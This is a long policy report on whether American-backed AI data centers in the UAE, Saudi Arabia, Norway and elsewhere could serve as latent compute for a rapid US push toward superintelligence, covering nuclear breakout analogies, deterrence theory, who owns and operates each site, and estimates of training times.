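# American-backed AI data centers in the Gulf and allied states as latent breakout capacity

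## What does it mean to call a data center abroad latent breakout capacity?

American companies and their partners are building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other partner countries. The best known is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. The chips in these data centers normally do commercial work, such as answering questions or writing software, but they can be used for other work. In a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, an American company or the American government might use them for a breakout, which is a rapid, concentrated push from existing capacity to a decisive lead. Latent capacity is compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) that was built for ordinary use but could be used for a breakout without building more.

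A data center in Texas is plainly American latent capacity, but one in Abu Dhabi is much less clearly so, because the United States does not govern the territory and the company that decides what the chips are used for may not be American.

### What an AI data center does

An AI data center holds racks of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), along with the power, cooling and networks that keep them running. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, ordinary data centers are unsuitable for two reasons. The racks draw too much power for air to cool them, so builders have to install liquid cooling. Training a large model also takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, which requires a far faster internal network than older data centers have.

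Training creates or improves a model by using chips to process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it.

The two activities compete for the same hardware. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The pace of progress then follows a simple rule:

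pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the installed compute, x is the share of it used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when models have reached capability F. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In the baseline, half the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. If a laboratory moved all its customer compute to capability research, x would rise from 0.50 to 0.95 and the pace would increase by about 38 percent. These values are assumptions, but they illustrate the sense in which the capacity is "latent", since the laboratory would only be changing the use of chips that are already running. The push would involve inference as well as training, because φ rises with F as AI models help with AI research, and they do so by running inference.

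Since frontier models need so much compute, analysts treat a country's stock of it as a rough measure of what the country could do in AI. They measure that stock in operations, chips, or the electric power the chips draw. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes one ranking that divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry count that puts the United States at about 54 percent of the world's capacity. Such counts usually assign chips to the state where they are located, which is harmless as long as that state is also the one that can use them.

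### The nuclear origin of the idea

The terms "latency" and "breakout" come from the study of nuclear weapons. A latent nuclear state has the knowledge and the plants to make a bomb quickly but has not made one; Japan is the usual example. The most important plants enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for either power reactors or weapons. Reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

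A state may have innocent reasons to want such a plant. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity and that other countries are considering building their own plants to protect against supply shocks. Analysts can still count the plants. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 built between 1939 and 2012 and records whether each depended on foreign assistance, served military purposes or may have been built in secret.

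Breakout time, the measure of nuclear latency, is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the usual threshold as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. A state can therefore shorten it by adding centrifuges or by stockpiling partly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

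Iran's breakout time has varied widely. It was two to three months before the interim nuclear deal of 2013 and rose to about twelve months under the full agreement of 2015. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures exclude the time needed to build the bomb itself, which a State Department official in 2022 expected to take Iran about another year. They also don't measure intent. In a public 2025 assessment, US intelligence judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, even though its breakout time had shrunk to days. Breakout time is useful for planning a response. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the one-year target was meant to give other countries enough time to react.

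### Where the analogy fails

For AI, breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the result, given the capacity already in place. If one knew how much computing the result required, the sum would be easy:

breakout time ≈ C / (N × r)

C is the number of operations still to perform, N is the number of chips, and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per day. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time if they worked together without loss of efficiency. A strong existing model is roughly like partly enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done.

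Gan calculates how growth in installed compute shortens the time a country needs to catch up, even when neither side improves its AI. In the model, two countries pause development while each country's compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, if the leader kept to the pause. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, although the gap between their AI models is the same.

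But nobody knows C. AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms that a nuclear analyst starts from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, would monitor training runs from 10^22 operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips get through in about a week, and forbid them above 10^24, which would take 1,600 such chips about a week. These limits looked safe to the drafters given the algorithms of mid-2025, and better algorithms would lower them. They mark where the drafters want training to stop and are not estimates of how much computation superintelligence would take. Any estimate of AI breakout time in months, including Gan's, therefore comes from a scenario.

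Unlike enriched uranium, which keeps almost indefinitely, GPUs also wear out within years, and newer ones surpass them even sooner. A data center that starts with 10 percent of a country's compute and never expands would have only 2.5 percent after a year if the national total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes. Latent capacity in chips therefore shrinks unless someone keeps buying new ones, which gives the sellers influence over how long it lasts.

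GPUs earn revenue every day, so an operator that diverts them to a breakout has to drop paying customers and loses revenue from the first hour. But commercial demand also provides an innocent explanation for almost any quantity of chips. A company can justify a very large data center by pointing to its orders, while a government with far more enriched uranium than its reactors could burn would struggle to explain it. Nuclear safeguards also require governments to declare their stocks of certain materials and let inspectors check them, and no international agency keeps a similar inventory of AI chips.

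### Why a rival would care about unused chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that rivals will act against a bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang led the AI company Scale AI when the paper appeared. The paper argues that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and leave its rivals subject to its will. Even without such a monopoly, the state might acquire weapons that give it a sweeping advantage while leaving every nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that destroys an enemy's critical infrastructure in a single attack. If the state loses control of the system, every state is in danger. A rival therefore has reason to want the project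 stopped even if it doesn't know which of these outcomes will happen.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project or threaten to, and the threat may be enough. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives cyberattacks on the project as an example of sabotage. Sabotage has to come early, because rivals can no longer stop a state that already has a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

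Capacity therefore matters before anyone uses it. A rival trying to stop a breakout has to notice it, decide what to do and act, all within the breakout time. If that time is long, the rival can wait for evidence of a push. If it is short, waiting may leave too little time to act, so the rival has to judge by what the other side could do. Israel and the United States faced a similar problem with Iran, which they bombed in June 2025 and again in February 2026 although it had no nuclear weapon. The strikes show that a state can be attacked while its capacity is still latent, but they do not prove that a short breakout time invites attack, because the dispute with Iran was about much more than centrifuges.

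The argument depends on rivals being able to see what is going on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only while states can clearly see and reach each other's AI projects. They think both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

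It is also unclear what line a state would have to cross before a rival intervened. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the theory into claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives about 70 percent to China expecting a near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect it, he gives 60 percent to Chinese sabotage that sets American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 percent to the United States backing down. The chance of all three is roughly 25 percent. One of his reasons for caution is that AI has no clear red lines. A nuclear strike is a single event, but the United States could add compute and enlarge its training runs gradually, never giving China a definite moment to step in. A program of data centers abroad fits this description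 well, since every campus opens with its own customers and commercial case.

Delaney also sets out how a defender of the theory would probably reply. One reply is that ambiguity can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, so it is more careful. Another is that sabotage could itself mark the line, because a rival would start with cyberattacks and small acts of damage, which would leave time to negotiate. These are good replies when there is a specific act to respond to, such as an aircraft crossing a border or even the start of a huge training run. A data center that opens on schedule and fills up with customers gives a rival no such act to respond to. The doubt about the theory therefore still mostly applies to the build-up of latent capacity, even if the replies work for the use of that capacity.

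### Who has a hold on a data center abroad?

So far, this report has used "the United States" to mean whoever would carry out the breakout, as if one party could decide on its own to use the chips. That is close enough for a data center on American soil with an American owner and operator, because its territory, law, ownership and daily operation all fall under the same state. For a data center abroad, these are divided among different states.

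The state hosting an American-run data center and the United States can both have valid legal claims over it. Richardson and colleagues explain that under the territorial principle a state has jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, which favors the host state. Under the nationality principle a state also has jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they act, which gives the United States a claim over an American operator in Abu Dhabi. Which claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

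American companies operate many data centers abroad. Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of them by value, and 56 percent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of the total value. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators. The figures are rough because they use investment as a stand-in for compute, and because the researchers could not identify any operator for more than half the projects. Collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced, so the figures are weak evidence about the Gulf today. They are still good evidence that a data center's location is a poor guide to who runs it.

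It helps to ask of each hold on a data center what it allows and who is likely to have it.

| Hold | What it allows | Who is likely to have it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and power | Applying local law, admitting or expelling staff, cutting the electricity | The host state |
| The building | Granting or refusing space and physical access | A local developer, often with links to the state |
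| The chips | Selling, leasing or moving them | Whoever paid: a local firm, an American cloud company or a financier |
| Operation | Deciding which jobs run and who may log in | The operator, which may own neither building nor chips |
| Model weights | Running, copying or deleting the model | The AI developer, though a copy sits on site while the model runs there |
| Parts and software | Supplying or withholding repairs, updates and new chips | Mostly American suppliers, within US export rules |

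Operation is the closest of these to what people usually mean by control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty over AI infrastructure similarly, as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them without relying too heavily on outsiders. Few countries are fully sovereign by that standard. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers, and an American-run campus in the Gulf would be much closer to managed interdependence.

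Using a data center for a breakout requires nearly all of these holds at once: power and a building, working chips, an operator willing to clear the customers off, and the weights of a model worth improving. A single hold can be enough to stop one. The host state can switch off the electricity without knowing anything about AI. If it tried seizure, taking control against the will of the owner or operator, it would get the chips but not necessarily the weights or next year's spare parts. An American operator can load the model and start the run, but the run lasts only as long as the host keeps the power on.

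## What has been built, and who owns and runs it?

Most of the American-backed computing capacity planned for the Gulf has not been built yet. The best-known figures, in gigawatts (GW), are for planned capacity. The AI clusters that companies in the region have confirmed as running in late 2026 are far smaller, measured in megawatts (MW).

Companies usually state the size of a data center in electric power, which converts only roughly into chips. Part of the power a site takes from the grid goes to cooling. The Emirati telecom company du's facilities draw 1.4 to 1.6 times the power their computers use, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). At that ratio, 200 MW from the grid would leave about 125 to 143 MW for computing. Chips also differ in how much power they draw. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands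 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a Saudi order in which 14 MW supplies about 6,000 of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, or roughly 2.3 kilowatts each, while the next generation needs about 3.3. At 2.3 kilowatts a chip, 200 MW for computing would run about 85,000 chips.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the UAE, the two governments unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such campus outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners. Work was starting on a first data center of 1 GW.

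A week later OpenAI named that 1 GW cluster Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as the first foreign site of Stargate, the company's infrastructure program, and lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. OpenAI expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

News reports often confuse the 5 GW campus with its 1 GW cluster, which matters most when they report the cost. Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses the name Stargate UAE for the whole campus and reports a cost of more than $30 billion, up from a forecast of around $20 billion in spring 2025. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the cluster alone. Reuters' version is more plausible because the research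 institute Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, estimates that the cluster will cost $37.9 billion. At that rate, the full 5 GW would cost about $190 billion.

The other 4 GW are still only planned. After Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf, officials will probably spread this part over several sites, according to people who spoke to Reuters in September 2026. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

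### Has the first phase opened?

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE probably had not opened by late November 2026. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, promised that this phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site. In September, Reuters still described the phase as due later in the year. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* called it almost finished and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company who said that work had continued throughout the war. Epoch AI's page, updated on November 23, lists the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation.

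That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site was a year old. The image, from November 16, 2025, showed two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimated when they would open by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster. The Ajman data center was running more than a year late and was now due in December 2026, so Epoch AI projected that the Abu Dhabi buildings would open the same month. This method would have missed a partial start in November 2026 or a new delay.

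The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also uses the Ajman site as a case study, because what companies publish about their data centers is often incomplete. Outsiders have few better ways to check than satellite imagery, but images of a roof and cooling equipment are not enough to determine how many chips are inside.

There is even less public information about chips. In December 2025 Al Mubarak put the number in the whole UAE at a "couple of thousand". The United States had just authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which at 2.3 kilowatts each would use about 80 MW, well under half of the first phase's capacity. Larger purchases became possible only in July 2026, when Washington loosened its rules, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Al Mubarak's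 figure is still the latest public count. Even if the two buildings open in December, they could stand partly empty for some time.

Epoch AI expects the first phase, once full, to supply as much computing as 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Its median estimate for completing the full one-gigawatt cluster is January 2028, which would require eight more 100 MW buildings. G42 estimated in October 2025 that the full cluster would take three years.

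### What already runs in the UAE

Smaller clusters are already running. Du has one in Dubai with about 4,000 Nvidia chips drawing 5.1 MW, and it has worked with the company NextGenAI on another of more than 13 MW, according to Khaleej Times. If the second cluster uses as much power per chip as the Saudi order, the two have 9,000 to 10,000 chips in total. That is several times Al Mubarak's figure, so either many chips arrived after he spoke or he was counting only the most advanced ones. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, also runs Nvidia hardware for government bodies and national businesses.

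Little of this is useful as American latent capacity. The chips come from an American company, but Emirati firms offer the computing mainly to Emirati customers, and an American laboratory would need those firms' consent to use it. The American cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its own data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, but they are general cloud infrastructure, and Iranian attacks damaged three of them in March 2026. Microsoft will have a stronger position as the main tenant of a data center that du is developing for about 2 billion dirhams (around $545 million). Du also plans an "AI Park" of up to 1 GW in Dubai, to be built in phases over five years.

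Some of the chips in Emirati announcements are going to the United States. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aleria is sending up to 16,000 Blackwell chips there, while the UAE gets 28 racks of Nvidia's next system. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW. Before that expansion, the site had about as much power as du's two Dubai clusters combined. The owners of these chips are Emirati, but the United States governs the territory, which is the reverse of the arrangement in Abu Dhabi.

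### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has put its program into one company, Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. When Humain launched in May 2025, Nvidia announced plans to sell it hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells, for up to 500 MW of capacity. The chip count and the capacity are consistent, since 500 MW would run roughly 150,000 to 215,000 chips, depending on the generation.

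The firm orders are much smaller. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced 84 MW of new capacity with about 27,000 chips. Installation of the first 14 MW, about 6,000 chips, was due to start in the fourth quarter. The other 70 MW would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The National's report of the deal gives no figure for how many of the original 18,000 chips have arrived, so Humain's operating capacity remains unknown.

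The part of the deal most relevant to a breakout is the 50 MW that Humain would dedicate to an unnamed American customer from June 2027. That customer would use chips in a Saudi state company's data center, much as OpenAI plans to do in Abu Dhabi. The remaining capacity would serve Humain's own cloud customers, including Saudi government entities.

Humain aims for about 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its 2030 target exceeds the 2.2 GW of data centers of every kind now under construction in the Middle East, which has about 1 GW already and 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. That would pay for about 66 MW at Epoch AI's estimate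 of the cost of Stargate UAE, although Humain could borrow much more against it.

### Norway and other partners

American companies also have projects in countries that the United States has promised to defend, such as Norway, a NATO member. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with the industrial group Aker, the British data center company Nscale, and Nvidia. EnergyTech's *230-MW Stargate Norway AI Project Unites OpenAI, NVIDIA and Hydropower* puts the planned capacity at 230 MW, slightly more than the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The site is near Narvik, in northern Norway, where hydropower is plentiful and cheap.

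OpenAI was to be a customer there. TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway* calls it an "offtaker" and defines that as a buyer of renewable energy, but in a deal of this kind the word more likely means a company that commits to rent the computing. Nscale's *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence* lists Narvik and Loughton, in the United Kingdom, among its locations but doesn't state whether either site is running. Neither the 2025 plan nor that list is good evidence of working chips.

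Cabral reports that South Korea, another treaty ally, has joined the Stargate UAE project as a partner. One of the largest AI data centers abroad, DayOne Nusajaya, is in Malaysia, which is neither in the Gulf nor a treaty ally. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's ranking of data centers by power put it fifth in the world at 473 MW. DayOne is based in Singapore, so the site's size alone is no reason to count it as American capacity.

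Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 percent of the 775 projects they studied. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia, 18 percent in Japan and 10 percent in India. Setbacks included delays, cancellations and difficulty finding customers. The usual causes were local politics or regulation and shortages of money, power, staff or chips. These rates are probably underestimates, because many of the projects were recent and companies have little reason to publicize delays.

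The table lists the main projects as they stood in late November 2026. The last row covers all kinds of data centers and overlaps with the rows above it.

| Project | Announced only | Under construction or being installed | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus outside Stargate UAE | 4 GW, layout under revision | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Stargate UAE | 800 MW | 200 MW, nearly complete | 0 MW, according to Epoch AI |
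| Du, Dubai | AI Park of up to 1 GW | Data center for Microsoft, size not stated | About 18 MW in two clusters |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 70 MW from mid-2027; goal of about 3 GW by 2030 | 14 MW, from the fourth quarter of 2026 | No public count |
| Stargate Norway | 230 MW, in the 2025 plan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| All data centers in the Middle East (JLL) | 12 GW | 2.2 GW | About 1 GW |

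### How much capacity abroad do American companies run?

The best available global estimate comes from Richardson and colleagues. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, then checked the underlying news articles and government announcements by hand. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided the cloud service on it.

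They attribute 48 percent of the sample's value to American operators, which is a minimum. They found no operator for another 36 percent, so the true share could be as high as 84 percent. American operators ran about three quarters of the value for which the operator was known.

The study has no separate figure for American ownership. Its closest measure counts American companies in any role, including owner, funder or hardware supplier. They had a role in projects worth 68 percent of the total, and 93 percent among projects with a reported AI use. Much of that may reflect chip sales, since every AI project with GPU information used American designs. A project that a country runs itself with chips bought from Nvidia would still count toward the 93 percent.

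Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's capacity the United States could claim jurisdiction over. They start with the 54 percent that an industry count places on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76 percent is only a rough guide because the 54 percent is based on a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies use, while the 48 percent measures investment in a wider mix of projects, some of which may never open. The researchers expect that Washington would have to negotiate with the host countries to use its jurisdiction.

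American operators are also unevenly spread, even among countries friendly with Washington. They were common in Europe, the Americas and parts of the Middle East, but in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa the researchers identified more than $10 billion in projects with no known American or Chinese operator.

### Who has each hold?

Stargate UAE shows that counting data centers by operator can obscure who owns them. The partners plan for G42 to build the cluster and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it, so under the study's definition its full value would probably count as American-operated. But Khazna, a G42 company, is developing the buildings, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips too.

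G42 also has unusually close ties to the government. Reuters reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Its American shareholders include Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has in turn backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These stakes give the UAE an interest in the American companies' success, but there is no public evidence that they give it any say over how the companies use their chips. According to EnterpriseAM, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows no Gulf investor with the 5 percent stake that would require disclosure.

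The next table applies the six holds from the previous section to Stargate UAE and to Stargate Norway as the partners announced it in 2025.

| Hold | Stargate UAE | Stargate Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and power | The UAE | Norway |
| The building | Khazna, part of G42 | Aker and Nscale |
| The chips | Probably G42; the purchase terms are not public | Probably Nscale and Aker |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle; who controls logins and could remove a customer is not public | Probably Nscale, with OpenAI as a customer |
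| Model weights | OpenAI, for its own models; which ones will be on site is not public | OpenAI, for any of its models that run there |
| Parts and software | Nvidia and Cisco, within US export rules | Nvidia, within US export rules |

In Abu Dhabi, the first three holds all belong to the same small group, since the man who controls the developer and the company that probably owns the chips is also a senior member of the government. If he and an American operator disagreed about how to use the cluster, the operator could not count on the building's owner to side with it against the state. The arrangement in Saudi Arabia is similar, because Humain belongs to a state fund and the crown prince is its chairman.

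In Norway, private companies separate from the government would own the building and the chips, but an American laboratory would have less control over daily operation than under the plan for Abu Dhabi. OpenAI would rent from Nscale, a British operator, and could use the chips for a breakout only if its contract allowed that or Nscale agreed.

G42's place in the table may also change. Under the July 2026 rule, its easy access to American chips ends in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or Washington renews its approval. Nobody outside the Commerce Department seems to know what becoming American would require. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests it could mean anything from registering in a US state to selling a majority of the shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. Registration alone would leave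 the same people in charge. A majority sale could give the building and the chips an American owner, though the land and the power supply would still be Emirati.

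## How much would these data centers add to an American breakout?

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, if filled with Nvidia's GB300 chips, could train a model on the scale of 2025's largest models in about two to three months. But it would have only a fifth of the power of the biggest AI sites in the United States. How much it would add to a breakout depends on how an American laboratory used the chips and whether they would otherwise be running in the United States.

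### How long would a training run take?

The computation in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × time

Public figures imply that 200 MW would run between 70,000 and 100,000 chips. The lower number comes from Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which says that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a 100 MW data center. The higher number comes from Stargate's most advanced American site, in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that in October 2026 Epoch raised its estimate for Abilene by 197 MW and 100,800 GB300-generation chips. At that ratio, 1.95 kilowatts per chip, 200 MW would run just over 100,000 chips.

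Cooling may explain much of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. At 1.95 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips use 68 MW, so the whole site would need almost 90 MW. The lower number therefore fits a site that draws 200 MW from the grid, and the higher one fits a site whose computing equipment alone uses 200 MW. Epoch AI estimates the first phase at the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips, which implies about 100,000 GB300s.

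Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, or 5 quadrillion per chip. But the rating applies only when the chip can skip half of its multiplications because they involve zeros. Ordinary training cannot rely on this, so the realistic peak is 2.5 quadrillion per chip.

No large training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some of them fail. At 35 percent of peak, a reasonable assumption, each chip performs about 7.6 × 10^19 useful operations a day. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model's training was 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take 66 days with 100,000 chips, or 95 days with 70,000.

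| Capacity | GB300 chips | Days for 5 × 10^26 operations | Operations possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 70,000 to 100,000 | 66 to 95 | 4.8 to 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 1 GW | 350,000 to 500,000 | 13 to 19 | 2.4 to 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 5 GW | 1.75 to 2.5 million | 2.6 to 3.8 | 1.2 to 1.7 × 10^28 |

The rows for 1 GW and 5 GW are rough estimates. They optimistically assume that a run loses no efficiency when spread over many more chips. They also assume that every chip is a GB300, which is too pessimistic for a site that opens in stages until 2028. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will supply as much computing as 2.02 million H100s, compared with about 1.27 million for 500,000 GB300s. At Epoch AI's figure, the run would take about eight days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia rates at twice the speed, could cut the time by up to half if the lower precision did not degrade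 the model.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would also only match the largest training runs of September 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest training runs have grown at the same pace, they quadrupled to about 2 × 10^27 operations by November 2026. A run of that size would occupy the first phase for nine to twelve months. The site could therefore quickly match last year's largest runs, but on its own it could not go much beyond this year's.

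The site would still be large by the standards of people who want to prevent superintelligence. The 2025 draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, and the first phase could pass that limit in three to five hours.

### How does that compare with American sites?

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, first in early November, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2, in Memphis, follows at 946 MW, and Abilene at 824 MW. Elsewhere, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would put it first, and Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would have about 19 percent of New Carlisle's power and 24 percent of Abilene's.

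The full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would roughly match New Carlisle, but not until 2028, when the American sites will be larger. The whole 5 GW campus would exceed the current combined capacity of the four American sites, which is 3.5 to 3.8 GW, but OpenAI plans to build more than that in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counts seven American Stargate sites with more than 9 GW planned, enough for the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which was about the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would equal a little over 1 percent of that total, and the full gigawatt about 10 percent.

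Chip purchases are just as lopsided. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) describes a planned expansion that would bring one American company to about 1.44 million chips. The 660,000 additional chips alone are six to ten times what the first phase in Abu Dhabi could hold.

### What could an American laboratory use the chips for?

It could train the new model in Abu Dhabi. It could also serve its customers from there, freeing more chips at home for training. Or it could use the site to do AI research with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. These uses need different things from the site, and the host state could do more damage by interrupting some than others.

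Training places the heaviest demands on the network. Each chip works on a small share of the data, calculates how the model's weights should change and combines its result with those of the other chips before the next step begins. A run repeats this many thousands of times, so a slow connection leaves all the chips idle. Each Nvidia GB300 has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, so 100,000 of them have a combined 80 million gigabits per second, far more than any cable between distant cities can carry. Engineers can train across several sites by exchanging results less often, but usually with some loss of efficiency.

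The total power of a campus is therefore weak evidence of how large a run it could hold. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. If Emirati officials do spread the rest of the campus over several sites, the three-day run in the table's last row becomes much less realistic.

A laboratory training in Abu Dhabi would also have to keep the new model's weights there, and it would need the host's consent for the whole run. Cutting the power would stop the chips within seconds, or once the fuel ran out if backup generators could carry the load. Laboratories save copies of a half-trained model at regular intervals, but the laboratory could lose all its work on the model if the only copies were in Abu Dhabi. If it had sent a recent copy to the United States, it could resume there after losing perhaps a few hours of work.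 It would then need 70,000 to 100,000 chips at home, which a company with a site like Abilene could free up by turning away customers.

Serving customers is much easier to move. A single GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model with several trillion weights, so racks can answer requests independently of each other. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the time a request takes to reach a distant data center is not significant for most current uses of AI. The Emirati government already promotes the campus for this purpose. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in a speech that American technology in Abu Dhabi could eventually serve nearly half the world's population (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*).

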